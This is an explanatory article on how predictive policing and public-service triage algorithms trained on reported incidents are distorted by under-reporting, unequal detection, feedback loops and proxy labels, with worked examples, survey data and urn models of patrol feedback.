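# Predictive policing and public-service triage: how algorithms trained on reported incidents go wrong, and how to test them

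## How incidents become records, and what an algorithm learns from them

Predictive policing uses past crime data to forecast where offences will happen, or who will commit or suffer them, so that a police force can decide where to send its officers. Public-service triage is the same practice in other parts of government, such as when a city ranks streets for repair, a child-protection office scores calls about families, or a tax authority picks returns to investigate. These agencies use software to set priorities because they have more possible work than their staff can do.

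Most of that software learns from recorded incidents, the events that appear in an agency's own data. Some are reported incidents, which a victim, resident or other outsider brought to the agency. Others are discovered incidents, which officials found because they were present or looking. Many events are neither reported nor discovered, so they leave no record.

### From event to database row

A couple in England come home to find the back door forced and their car keys and car gone. Whether any database records the burglary depends first on whether they call the police. According to ONS, the UK's national statistics office, victims who do not report a crime most often say they thought the police would not be interested, the police could do nothing, or the crime was too trivial.

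If they do call, the police follow the process described in *Crime recording process*, by HMICFRS, which inspects police forces in England and Wales. Staff open an incident log and give it an opening code, such as burglary. Someone then decides, on the balance of probability, whether a crime took place. The victim's belief that it did is usually enough unless there is credible evidence against it. If one offender commits a burglary and a car theft against the same victim, the police record one crime, but if there are two victims, they record one for each. The force must make the record within 24 hours of deciding that a crime took place, and can cancel it later if verifiable information shows that no crime happened.

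A patrolling officer might also have noticed the broken door before the couple got home, which would make this a discovered incident. The staff's decision also affects which incidents are recorded. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives an example from Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents.

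When a driver in Chicago reports a pothole to 311, the number for non-emergency city services, the call becomes a row in a public dataset. According to the notes to the City of Chicago's *311 Service Requests*, a new call about a spot within four addresses of an open request gets the status "Duplicate (Open)". The crew also fills every other pothole on the block, so one row can stand for several repairs. But a request also gets the status "Completed" when the inspector finds no pothole, or finds that someone has already filled it. The number of completed requests can therefore be higher or lower than the number of potholes.

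City crews also find potholes that nobody reported. In KPRC 2's *Houston says 99% of reported potholes are patched within a day* (2026), the city's public works director said crews had made almost 25,000 proactive repairs that year, compared with about 1,500 potholes reported through 311. On those figures, a model trained only on Houston's 311 requests would learn from about one pothole in eighteen.

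Police data often do not show whether an officer on patrol or a member of the public reported an incident. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared 23,760 crime predictions with police reports that lacked this information.

### The count is a product

Write $N$ for the number of true incidents in a place and $p$ for the probability that any one of them reaches the database. The expected number of records is then

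$$R = N \times p$$

The probability $p$ depends on the reporting rate $r$ (the share of true incidents that someone reports), the detection rate $d$ (the share that officials find) and $s$, the share of reported or detected incidents that staff record. If reporting and detection are independent, $p = s(r + d - rd)$. Subtracting $rd$ avoids double-counting incidents that residents report and officials also find.

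Suppose two hypothetical districts, A and B, each have 100 burglaries. Victims report 30% of them in A and 15% in B. Officers discover none on their own, and staff record every report. The database therefore holds 30 burglaries for A and 15 for B, which looks like a two-to-one difference in crime. A commander who assigns patrols in proportion to the records sends two thirds of them to A, though both districts had the same number of burglaries.

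Nothing in the records would warn the commander, because quite different cities produce the same two numbers:

| True burglaries in A | Reporting rate in A | True burglaries in B | Reporting rate in B | Records in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 100 | 15% | 30 and 15 |
| 60 | 50% | 30 | 50% | 30 and 15 |
| 40 | 75% | 150 | 10% | 30 and 15 |

In the last row, B has nearly four times as many burglaries as A. More data of the same kind would not help. Ten years of records would give very precise estimates of 30 and 15 recorded burglaries a year, but each figure would still be the number of burglaries multiplied by the share that gets recorded.

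Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021) express this statistically in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*. If true events follow a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events) with mean $\lambda$, and each is reported with probability $p$, then the reports follow a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda p$. Every pair of $\lambda$ and $p$ with the same product therefore fits the data equally well, including the pair with $p = 1$, which assumes that everything was reported. An analyst who fits a model to raw counts in effect makes that assumption.

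Adding variables can improve the estimates, for instance by assuming that some facts about a district affect only how much crime there is and others affect only how much people report. That is a strong assumption, and the estimates can be poor even when it holds. Brennan and colleagues simulated 50 data points for which it did hold, and still could not tell whether reporting rose or fell with the variable that drove it.

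What separates the factors is information from outside the counts. A victim survey is the obvious source: *Surveying Residential Burglaries* (2012) takes a town with 1,000 recorded burglaries and a national survey's reporting rate of 0.573, and dividing one by the other gives about 1,745 actual burglaries. The same work points out that anyone who compares areas by police counts is assuming that victims everywhere report at the same rate. If they did, the counts would be too low but the ranking of districts would be right. For service requests, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, proved that nobody can separate how often problems occur from how readily residents report them if the analyst throws away repeat reports of the same problem. (They keep the repeats, which turn out to be very useful.)

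### What agencies do with the records

The simplest use of incident records is a hot-spot map. A hot spot is a small area that police choose for extra patrol because the records show many incidents there, or because a model predicts many. To make the map, an analyst divides the city into a grid, and each past incident adds to the scores of nearby cells. *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2011) describes a version in which each incident adds $1/((1+t)(1+d))$, where $t$ is its age in weeks and $d$ is its distance from the cell in half cell-widths. Incidents more than two months old or more than 400 metres away add nothing. A burglary one week old and half a cell-width away adds a quarter of a point.

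Their own proposal became the basis of PredPol, a product launched in 2011 and later sold as Geolitica. It borrows from seismology. An earthquake raises the chance of another nearby for a while, and so does a burglary, since burglars return to houses and streets they know. In 5,376 reported burglaries from the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles, the model attributed about 13% to the after-effects of earlier ones, and most of those struck the same house again. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the formula that police in Los Angeles and Kent tried out:

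$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i^n < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i^n)}$$

Here $\lambda_n(t)$ is the expected rate of crime at time $t$ in box $n$, a square 150 metres across. The baseline $\mu_n$ is constant over time, and is large if the box had many crimes over the past 365 days. The sum runs over every earlier crime in the box, with the $i$-th at time $t_i^n$. Each adds an aftershock, where $\theta$ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off directly and $\omega$ is the speed at which the effect fades. With invented values of $\theta = 0.2$ and $\omega = 0.1$ per day, a burglary raises the rate in its box by 0.02 crimes a day at first and by about half that a week later, adding 0.2 crimes in total. As long as $\theta$ is below 1, the chain of aftershocks dies out. In the trials, the software re-estimated all this every night, ranked the boxes and printed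 the top 20 on a map for officers to patrol when they had time.

That sum includes only recorded crimes. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) points out that PredPol therefore predicts where incidents will be reported or discovered, rather than where crime will happen, because it has no other data. If residents of one box start to report half as often, its baseline shrinks, the unreported burglaries produce no aftershocks, and the forecast falls by about half.

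A risk score rates a person or household instead of a place. A statistical model estimates the probability of a recorded outcome from facts on file, such as earlier arrests or earlier calls about a family. The Markup (2021) reports that the Chicago police's Strategic Subject List scored people on their risk of committing or suffering gun violence, and that deputies in Pasco County, Florida, made more than 12,500 checks on people the sheriff's software had marked as future offenders.

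Inspectorates and public works departments tend to want a list of addresses ranked by urgency. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) observes that if the ranking depends only on reports of fallen trees or flooded basements, inspectors will systematically neglect neighbourhoods where residents report less.

### Five ways to go wrong

Unequal reporting means that reporting rates differ between places or groups. Boston's Street Bump app collected data on road conditions from the phones of volunteers as they drove. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that the app's data will underrepresent poor people if fewer of them own smartphones. The direction of the error is harder to predict for crime. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive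 policing systems*, reviewed research on American victims and found no consistent link between a neighbourhood's poverty and how likely its residents are to report crime.

Unequal detection also distorts the records, because officials find a larger share of incidents where they look harder. Suppose two districts have 100 drug offences each and nobody reports any, but patrols find 20 in one and 5 in the other. The first district then has four times as many recorded offences, and the difference comes entirely from the patrols.

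In a feedback loop, an algorithm's output changes the data it later learns from. If a force sends more officers to a district with 20 recorded drug offences, they might record 30 the next year. The software then ranks the district even higher, although the number of offences committed has not changed. Ensign and colleagues proved that, in a simple model, this loop can continue until nearly all patrols go to one district. Developers reply that patrols deter crime, which would lower the count. That may well be right for burglary, but it is less convincing for offences that are recorded mainly because an officer was there.

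Proxy labels and selective labels usually occur together. A proxy label is the recorded outcome that an algorithm learns to predict in place of the outcome people care about. Labels are selective when the agency knows outcomes only for the cases it chose to act on. For example, a bail algorithm meant to predict new crimes learns from re-arrests, because no court has a list of all the crimes defendants commit. It also learns only from defendants whom judges released, since those who were detained had no chance to reoffend outside.

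Evaluators commonly pick a reasonable proxy and test the algorithm as if the proxy were the real target. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses the use of re-arrest as a proxy, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats bail, loans and health care as cases of the same missing-outcome problem. According to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), the result of an evaluation can depend heavily on which proxy the evaluator picked. This problem affects maps as well as scores. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), whose cases include a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police, warns that arrest is a poor proxy for offending.

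Circular validation means testing an algorithm against records that come from the same process as its training data. If districts A and B again have 100 burglaries each next year, and victims again report 30 and 15, a model that forecast 30 and 15 gets a perfect score.

Published accuracy figures often measure how well a method predicts reported crime. In the 2011 test, with 10% of the area flagged, the self-exciting model predicted 660 of 2,627 burglaries and the older kind of hot-spot map predicted 547. All 2,627 had been reported to the Los Angeles police, who also supplied the training data. The paper on the 2015 trials acknowledges that the target crimes are underreported, but defends the comparison on the ground that both methods face the same underreporting. The comparison does show which method is better at predicting records, but a method that favours places where people report more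 crime will also score higher. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulates patrols in Baltimore, has the same problem and lists among its limitations the untrue assumption that the database includes every crime that happened.

### Why leaving out race and income does not help

PredPol (2019) listed its software's inputs as the type, place and time of each incident plus a case number, and denied using any demographic or economic data. That denial was the company's standard answer to charges of bias. The Markup quotes its claim that leaving race out removes the risk of the civil-rights violations seen with other models.

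Removing race and income from the inputs does not fix the error. The example of Districts A and B uses only counts by place, and its results are still wrong by a factor of two. The error is in the outcome that the model learns to predict, so deleting an input does not remove it. Patrol habits set the detection rates before anyone chose the inputs, and location data alone can create a feedback loop. Re-arrest still stands in for reoffending, and the test records still come from the same agency. In a segregated city, location also reveals much of the deleted information about race and income, and The Markup found that PredPol's predictions still clustered in Black, Latino and poor areas.

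The company's choice of crimes gave it a better argument. It said that it took its data from victims and, as Akpinar and colleagues report, that it left out arrests, drug offences and traffic citations, the records that depend most on where officers look. This reduces unequal detection and weakens the feedback loop, but it does nothing about unequal reporting. When Akpinar and colleagues simulated a system that learned only from victims' reports, predicted hot spots still moved away from high-crime areas where few victims report and towards areas where more do. The statistician Kristian Lum had already argued in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that arrests, citizens' reports and any mixture of them all reflect uneven documentation, and that machine learning will at best leave the unevenness as it is.

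Dropping these variables can make the errors harder to correct. To correct the counts, an analyst has to estimate $p$ for each neighbourhood. Liu and colleagues found that New York residents reported street-tree problems faster where incomes were higher and where more people had degrees or were white. An agency that ignores income or race therefore loses some of its best evidence about what is missing from its records.

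## Checking police records against independent measures

The National Crime Victimization Survey is the largest count of crime in the United States that does not rely on police records. It asks people what crimes they have suffered and whether the police found out. *When Crime Statistics Diverge* (Lauritsen and Lopez, 2025) treats it as one of the country's two main measures of crime, alongside the FBI's count of offences known to the police.

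### What victims tell the survey

The Census Bureau runs the National Crime Victimization Survey for the Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics. In a typical year it interviews about 240,000 people aged 12 or over, in about 150,000 households. A household stays in the sample for three and a half years, and every six months its members answer questions about the previous six months. Anyone who mentions a crime then describes the incident and the offender, and explains why they did or did not report it to the police.

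*Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) gives the newest reporting rates, 48% for violent crime and 30% for property crime. The violent crime rate excludes homicide because the survey relies on interviews with victims. The survey counts a crime as reported if a witness called or if officers were already at the scene, so these figures include some incidents that police discovered themselves. The table adds the 2018 rates that Akpinar and colleagues quote from the same survey.

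| Violent offence | 2018 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 63% | 42% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 61% | 57% | 69% |
| Simple assault | 38% | 41% | 40% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 25% | 46% | 24% |

The share of robberies reported to police rose from 42% to 73% in a year. The increase passes the bureau's test of statistical significance, but it is hard to believe that victims changed their habits that much in so short a time. Few households suffer a robbery in any given year, and in 2024 the bureau gave half its sample a new questionnaire and based that year's figures on the other half. In *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, the crime analyst Jeff Asher thinks the smaller sample is the most likely reason that reporting of serious violence seemed to rise.

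Property crimes are much more common, and their rates hardly changed. In 2024 the police learned of 75% of motor vehicle thefts, 41% of burglaries and 25% of other household thefts. These differences affect any model that pools property crimes. Households suffered almost 13 other thefts for every vehicle theft, but the police learned of only about four for every vehicle theft they knew about. A hot-spot map of all recorded thefts therefore gives vehicle theft about three times its proper weight relative to other thefts.

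The 2024 split also shows how much the count depends on the questions. The bureau divided the households at random, so apart from sampling error the two halves should have suffered the same amount of crime. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives estimates of 561,000 rapes and sexual assaults from the old questionnaire and 911,000 from the new one. The two robbery estimates were nearly equal. Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, observes that the gap was generally wider for crimes that victims often don't report to the police. If none of the additional sexual assaults had been reported to the police, the reporting rate for that offence would be under 15% instead of 24%. The bureau has used only the new questionnaire since January 2025, but its first results do not include reporting rates, and the full bulletin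 is due in 2027.

### Who reports

In 2024, the share of violent crimes that the police learned of varied most clearly by age. It was 22% for victims aged 12 to 17 and 58% for those aged 65 or over. The share varied much less by race, at 51% for Black victims and 48% for both white and Hispanic victims. The figures by income are too erratic to show whether the share differs between rich and poor households. For households earning under $25,000, it was 39% in 2023 and 56% in 2024.

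In the research that Akpinar and colleagues reviewed, victims were more likely to report if they were older or female, if the offender had a weapon or injured them, or if a third person was present. Victims reported 44% of assaults by Black people on Black people, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. These figures come from 5,191 assaults in 40 metropolitan areas from 1996 to 2004, so the rates may have changed since. Neighbourhood disadvantage was associated with a difference in reporting for simple assault, but not for robbery or aggravated assault.

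An analyst who assumed that Black neighbourhoods report less, and scaled up their assault counts to compensate, could therefore make the error larger. A national adjustment by race would also be unsafe, because in the same 40 areas the race of victim and offender mattered more to reporting where Black and white residents had a wider income gap and were more segregated.

### Arrests compared with offences

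Risk scores that predict re-arrest depend not only on which crimes are reported but also on whom the police arrest. Developers worried about biased arrests often predict only arrests for violent crime, where officers have less discretion. Some evidence supports this choice, since the racial mix of people arrested for violence roughly matches the mix of offenders that victims describe in the national survey.

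A match on average could still hide large differences in the chance of arrest. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues looked for such differences in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Every incident had one victim and one offender, each listed as Black or white. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

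| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder or non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |

Other research finds that minorities run a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. Here Black offenders were less likely than white offenders to be arrested, and most of the gap comes from where the offences took place. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in the Nashville area. Within each place, they arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults with a Black offender and 5% of those with a white one, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit lowered Michigan's rate for Black offenders in the same way.

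Some gap remained within police agencies, so Fogliato and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for injuries, weapons, the time of day and many other factors. White offenders were still slightly more likely to be arrested for assault, and more clearly so for robbery. They then refitted the model on different subsets of the incidents and found that the association was weaker, and for some offences reversed, when the victim was Black. They concluded that no single number from such a model measures the effect of race, a criticism that also applies to earlier studies that reported one.

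The researchers offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into less serious violence against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less with investigations. The data contain almost nothing on cooperation, so they can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. The comparison also includes only incidents the police knew about, and some agencies may submit few incidents that ended without an arrest. Such underreporting could explain part of the difference between states in the share of simple assaults that led to an arrest, which ranged from under 35% in Arkansas to 82% in Vermont.

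Differences in arrest rates distort risk scores trained on arrests. If a man in Memphis and a man in Nashville each have a 40% chance of committing one assault that the police hear about, then at local arrest rates the first has about a 10% chance of re-arrest and the second about 22%. The score would rate people like the second man as twice as dangerous. It would also underrate people inclined to commit rape, since few rapes lead to an arrest.

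Rotaru, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Event-level prediction of urban crime reveals a signature of enforcement bias*, studied the same question with a forecasting model trained on Chicago's public logs of crimes and arrests. They checked its predictions against the following year, then raised the crime rate in the model to see how arrests would respond. Arrests rose in wealthier areas and fell in poorer ones, and the researchers found a similar bias across eight US cities. An early version of the work, *Long-range Event-level Prediction and Response Simulation for Urban Crime and Global Terrorism* (2019), suggests that police with limited resources prioritise wealthier neighbourhoods.

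That fits the Memphis figures, but it is weaker evidence. The extra crime was simulated, and the model's only data on real crime came from the police's own logs. If victims in poorer areas cooperate less, or if more of the incidents recorded there are minor, arrests there would rise less when crime rises, even if police treated all areas fairly.

### Measuring where the police are

American police forces rarely publish where their officers spend their time. *Detecting disparities in police deployments using dashcam data* (Franchi, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) uses 24.8 million images of New York from rideshare drivers' dashboard cameras to observe where police are deployed. The researchers trained a model to spot marked police vehicles, which it found in about 233,000 of the images.

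Police vehicles appeared almost 20 times as often in the most heavily policed neighbourhood as in the least. Their presence was heavy both in dense, wealthy commercial districts and in poorer neighbourhoods with larger shares of Black and Hispanic residents. Incidents that police discover themselves are therefore likely to be overrepresented in both kinds of area, and a correction based only on income or race would miss the commercial districts. The method misses unmarked cars and officers on foot, and it cannot distinguish patrolling cars from parked ones. Emma Pierson, one of the researchers, described the results to Gothamist as "preliminary evidence" of disparities.

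Phones can track officers who have left their cars. *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (Chen, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) used anonymised phone data to follow nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large US cities. Officers spent 0.27% more time in a neighbourhood for each additional percentage point of Black residents. A later version of the paper (Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at 0.36%. At these rates, a neighbourhood with 50 points more Black residents would get roughly 14% or 18% more police time.

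The disparity remained after the researchers controlled for population density, socioeconomic status and the demand for policing that crime creates. The last control is difficult because a measure of demand taken from police data would carry over the errors this kind of study is meant to avoid. Even so, data from phones and cameras can measure police attention in places where officers recorded nothing, which arrest records cannot do.

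### Why records of stops can hide bias

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, showed that police records can hide racial bias because they include the people officers stopped but leave out those they saw and let pass. If officers discriminate in choosing whom to stop, the people in the records are not comparable across races, and a comparison between them that looks fair can be badly wrong.

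Suppose officers see 1,000 Black and 1,000 white pedestrians. In each group, 100 are doing something that would get anyone stopped, and officers stop them all. Officers also stop another 100 Black pedestrians whom they would have ignored if those pedestrians were white. In the first set of stops, officers use force against 30% of the Black pedestrians and 20% of the white ones. In the additional stops, where the pedestrians are doing little to prompt a stop, they use force against 10%.

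The records contain 200 stops of Black people, 40 with force, and 100 stops of white people, 20 with force. An auditor would find no disparity, because both rates are 20%. Yet officers were 1.5 times as likely to use force on Black people as on white people in the same situation, and they used force on ten Black people who would not have been stopped had they been white.

If officers would also have stopped every white person they stopped had that person been Black, and if the two groups of pedestrians are otherwise alike, the error has a simple form. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in force rates that the records show, $f_w$ the rate for white people in the records, and $\rho$ the share of stops of Black people that would not have happened had they been white. The average effect of race on force, among the Black people stopped, is

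$$\Delta + \rho f_w$$

In the example, $\Delta = 0$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $f_w = 0.2$, so race added 10 percentage points to the risk of force, none of which appears in the records. More stop records would not reveal $\rho$, because it depends on people who never entered the database.

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2022) replied in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* that researchers can still measure bias in a later decision when the stops are biased, if the records contain everything about a case that affected both who appears in each group and the later decision. In the example, if the database marked which stops were serious, comparing only those would show the 30% and the 20%. This is right about the later decision, but it leaves out the harm done by the stop itself. It also requires reliable stop records, which may be hard to get because the officer who made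 the stop writes down the reason for it.

New York's stop-and-frisk database records over 5 million stops from 2003 to 2013 but omits encounters that did not lead to a stop. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) reanalyses the stops using mobile-phone data on people's movements, because the people on a street at a given hour may differ from those who live there.

Residents who call 911 also influence who gets stopped. *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (2024) links New York's 911 calls to its pedestrian stops from 2018 to 2020 and finds that calls led to 21,130 of the 34,009 stops, or 62%. A study limited to what officers saw on patrol would miss any bias in whom residents call the police about.

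### What the surveys leave out

Victim surveys come closest to a count of crime that is independent of the police, but they are far too coarse to check the maps that predictive policing produces. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Criminal victimization statistics for the 22 largest U.S. states now available* (2025) gives estimates only for those states, each pooled over three years. There are about 12 burglaries or trespasses a year for every 1,000 American households, so a survey would need to cover some 8,300 households in each neighbourhood to record 100 a year. Few cities pay for surveys close to that size, although Bogotá's chamber of commerce surveys residents by district.

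*Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* (Lohr, 2025) lists children under 12, prisoners, nursing-home residents, homeless people and foreign tourists among those the survey does not cover, although the FBI's figures include crimes against them. The survey also covers only individuals and households, so it misses shoplifting and burglaries of businesses. Drug offences usually have no victim to interview, so researchers studying Oakland used a survey of drug use instead.

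The survey also relies on people remembering what happened over six months. Victims of repeated abuse often cannot separate one attack from the next, so interviewers ask how many there were and take details of the latest. The bureau counts at most 10, so someone whose partner attacked them 50 times adds 10 to the total.

Many people also refuse to take part. In 2025, 53% of eligible households completed interviews, and 78% of eligible people within them did, so the survey covered about 41% of the people it was meant to. A lapse in government funding also cancelled the October and November interviews, so the bureau gave extra weight to the other four months of that half-year. Such weighting works if the people who answered resemble those who did not. That is doubtful for the question that matters most here, whether people report crimes to the police, because someone who would not call the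 police after a burglary may also be less willing to describe it to a government interviewer.

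## Mathematical models of feedback between patrols and data

No victim survey is detailed enough to check a patrol map square by square, so researchers have used mathematical models to work out how a feedback loop would affect such a map. The models can show what conditions produce a loop, how large the error gets and how quickly it grows. They can't show that a particular police force has such a loop, but the force could check whether those conditions hold.

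The idea of feedback between patrols and data is older than predictive policing software. *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* traces it to Bernard Harcourt, who in 2006 called the feedback the "ratchet effect" and argued that it can start even when a police force's first information is accurate.

### One officer and two areas

Ensign and colleagues modelled this feedback with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. The urn holds balls of two colours, one for area A and one for area B, and the starting numbers represent recorded incidents. Each morning someone draws a ball at random, sends the city's only officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour is added. An area with more records is therefore more likely to be visited, and only visits produce new records.

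Suppose first that crime is equally common in both areas. If 60 of the 100 balls belong to A, the next ball has a 60% chance of belonging to A, so on average A's share stays at 60% rather than moving towards the correct 50%. The share drifts by chance, moves less as the urn fills, and settles at a value drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with 6 and 4 balls, A's final share averages 60% and has a 95% chance of falling between about 30% and 86%. If it starts with 60 and 40, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. A larger archive therefore makes the final share more predictable by keeping it closer to the original imbalance.

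Now let the officer find a crime on 10% of days in A and 11% of days in B. If $x$ is A's share of the balls, and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the two crime rates, the average push on $x$ is proportional to

$$(\lambda_A - \lambda_B)\,x(1-x)$$

This is negative for every mixed urn, because $\lambda_A$ is smaller. Ensign and colleagues applied a limit theorem from Renlund (2010), *Generalized Polya urns via stochastic approximation*. It shows that the share converges to a point where the push is zero and nearby values move towards it. Here that point is $x = 0$, so the officer ends up always patrolling B, although B has only 52% of the crime.

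The theorem gives the long-run split of patrols but not how quickly the urn approaches it, and the speed matters. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and follows its average path, B does not get 90% of the patrols until the urn holds more than three trillion balls. Ensign and colleagues also used rates of 3.69 and 2.82 crimes a day, taken from a simulation of drug policing in Oakland. At those rates, from the same start, the busier area gets about three quarters of the patrols after ten years but takes more than 900 years to reach 90%.

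Real software would probably reach this point faster than the urn model. The urn keeps every ball, whereas PredPol's baseline used only the past 365 days. If old balls disappear after a year on average, the busier Oakland area reaches 90% in eight or nine years. Most software also ranks places and sends officers to the top of the list instead of choosing at random, so in a two-area city with one officer, the area with just one more record could get every patrol from the first day.

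The equal-rates result also has a counterpart in a more realistic model. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, scattered simulated crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 cells and ran an earthquake-style forecasting model on them for 40 simulated days. Feedback loops appeared even though every cell was equally dangerous. Such a model treats a chance cluster as the start of a series of crimes, and patrols sent there then record more crimes that appear to continue the series.

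### Adding residents' reports

So far, the urn model has included only data from the officer. In most cities, residents of both areas also report crimes, wherever the officer is, and these reports weaken the feedback.

Give discovered incidents a weight of $w$ and reported incidents a weight of $1-w$, and assume that both kinds follow the true crime rates. On an average day the officer adds $w x \lambda_A$ balls for area A and its residents add $(1-w)\lambda_A$. The same reasoning applies to B, where the officer spends the remaining $1-x$ of the time. The split stops moving when new balls arrive in the same proportion as the balls already there:

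$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{\lambda_A\,(1 - w + wx)}{\lambda_B\,(1 - wx)}$$

With the Oakland rates and equal weights ($w = 0.5$), this rearranges to $0.435x^2 + 2.82x - 1.845 = 0$. The positive root is 0.599, so Area A gets about 60% of the patrols. Its correct share is $3.69/(3.69+2.82)$, or 56.7%.

An error of three percentage points is hardly a runaway loop. But equal weights are a mild case, because reports come in from both areas every day and the officer visits only one. Solving the same equation for other weights shows how quickly the result changes:

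| Weight on discovered incidents | Discovered incidents as a share of new data | Long-run share of patrols in area A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 56.7% |
| 25% | 15% | 57.8% |
| 50% | 34% | 59.9% |
| 75% | 61% | 65.7% |
| 90% | 83% | 77.6% |
| 99% | 98% | 96.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Much of the disagreement over whether predictive policing has a feedback loop is therefore about the values in the middle column, which police forces could measure if they recorded how each incident came to their attention. Brantingham (2018), in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, expects the share to be low for most property crime and high for drug use. Brantingham co-founded PredPol, but his reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If police were good at discovering burglaries, victim surveys would not find so many that the police never heard of. He concedes that precise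 numbers are hard to find.

He and two colleagues also argued, in a passage that *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* quotes, that any loop in reported crime would lead "toward places where citizens are placing calls for service". This offers limited reassurance, because the 56.7% in the top row of the table depends on residents of both areas reporting at the same rate. If crime is equal but A's residents report twice as much of it, there is no runaway feedback, but the error is larger than in the equal-weights case.

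Brantingham used a simulation to test how much bad records would affect the earthquake formula's estimates. He generated 620 crimes at one location, deleted between 2% and 20% of them at random, and re-estimated the model each time. The estimated baseline crime rate fell in proportion to the deletions, but nearly all the changes stayed within the variation between runs with perfect data. The effect of adding false records became detectable sooner, at around 5%. He concludes that moderate bias is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation.

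That may be true, but the bias can still do harm because it pushes a location the same way in the ranking every month, while ordinary fluctuation pushes it up one month and down the next. The simulation also left out patrols, so its errors could not compound. Brantingham says that deleting crimes at random is not particularly realistic.

### Discounting what patrols find

The police force in the urn model knows how often it sent the officer to each area but doesn't use this information. With it, the force could work out how much of the difference in discoveries comes from the difference in visits.

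Suppose a police force sends 900 of its 1,000 patrols to area A and 100 to area B, and in each area one patrol in ten finds a crime. The force records 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Ensign and colleagues propose dropping each discovered incident with a probability equal to its area's share of the patrols. The force then discards about 90% of A's incidents and 10% of B's, which leaves about nine in each area.

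Statisticians call this Horvitz-Thompson weighting, which divides each observation by its probability of entering the sample. Here $90/0.9$ and $10/0.1$ both equal 100. Weighting keeps all the data and extends easily to more than two areas. Dropping incidents is easier to put into practice because it changes only the software's input. A police force could do it without the vendor's help and without knowing how the program works.

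Under this rule, area A gains balls at the rate $x(1-x)\lambda_A$ and B at the rate $(1-x)x\lambda_B$. The ratio of these rates is $\lambda_A/\lambda_B$ whatever the current split, so patrols no longer affect the software's estimate of relative crime, and the loop stops. When Ensign and colleagues simulated the rule with the Oakland rates, the split settled near the correct share instead of drifting further towards A. Reported incidents need no discount because they don't depend on where the officer went, and the rule works for any mixture of reported and discovered incidents.

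The correction works in the model, but the proof assumes that officers discover the same share of crimes per visit in both areas. If officers search twice as many people per shift in A, the correction removes the effect of the extra visits but not of the extra searches. The proof also assumes that reports follow true crime, so the correction does not remove errors from unequal reporting. And the force must know where its officers actually went, which may differ from where the software sent them.

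The correction also makes the estimates less precise. B's corrected total is based on ten incidents, each counted ten times, so chance variation in B from month to month can greatly change the whole map. With a 99/1 split, each incident in B would count a hundred times, and with no patrols in B, there would be no incidents to weight.

Mohler, Raje and colleagues (2018), two of whom co-founded PredPol, accept in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing* that the earthquake model can amplify biased arrests. They tried a remedy that needs no patrol logs, a penalty that pushes the model towards equal patrols per resident for each racial group. In Indianapolis crime data, the model without the penalty gave Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as many patrols per head as white residents, and Hispanic residents two to four times as many. The penalty removed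 most of the gap, but the model scored 30% to 250% higher on an index of accuracy without it.

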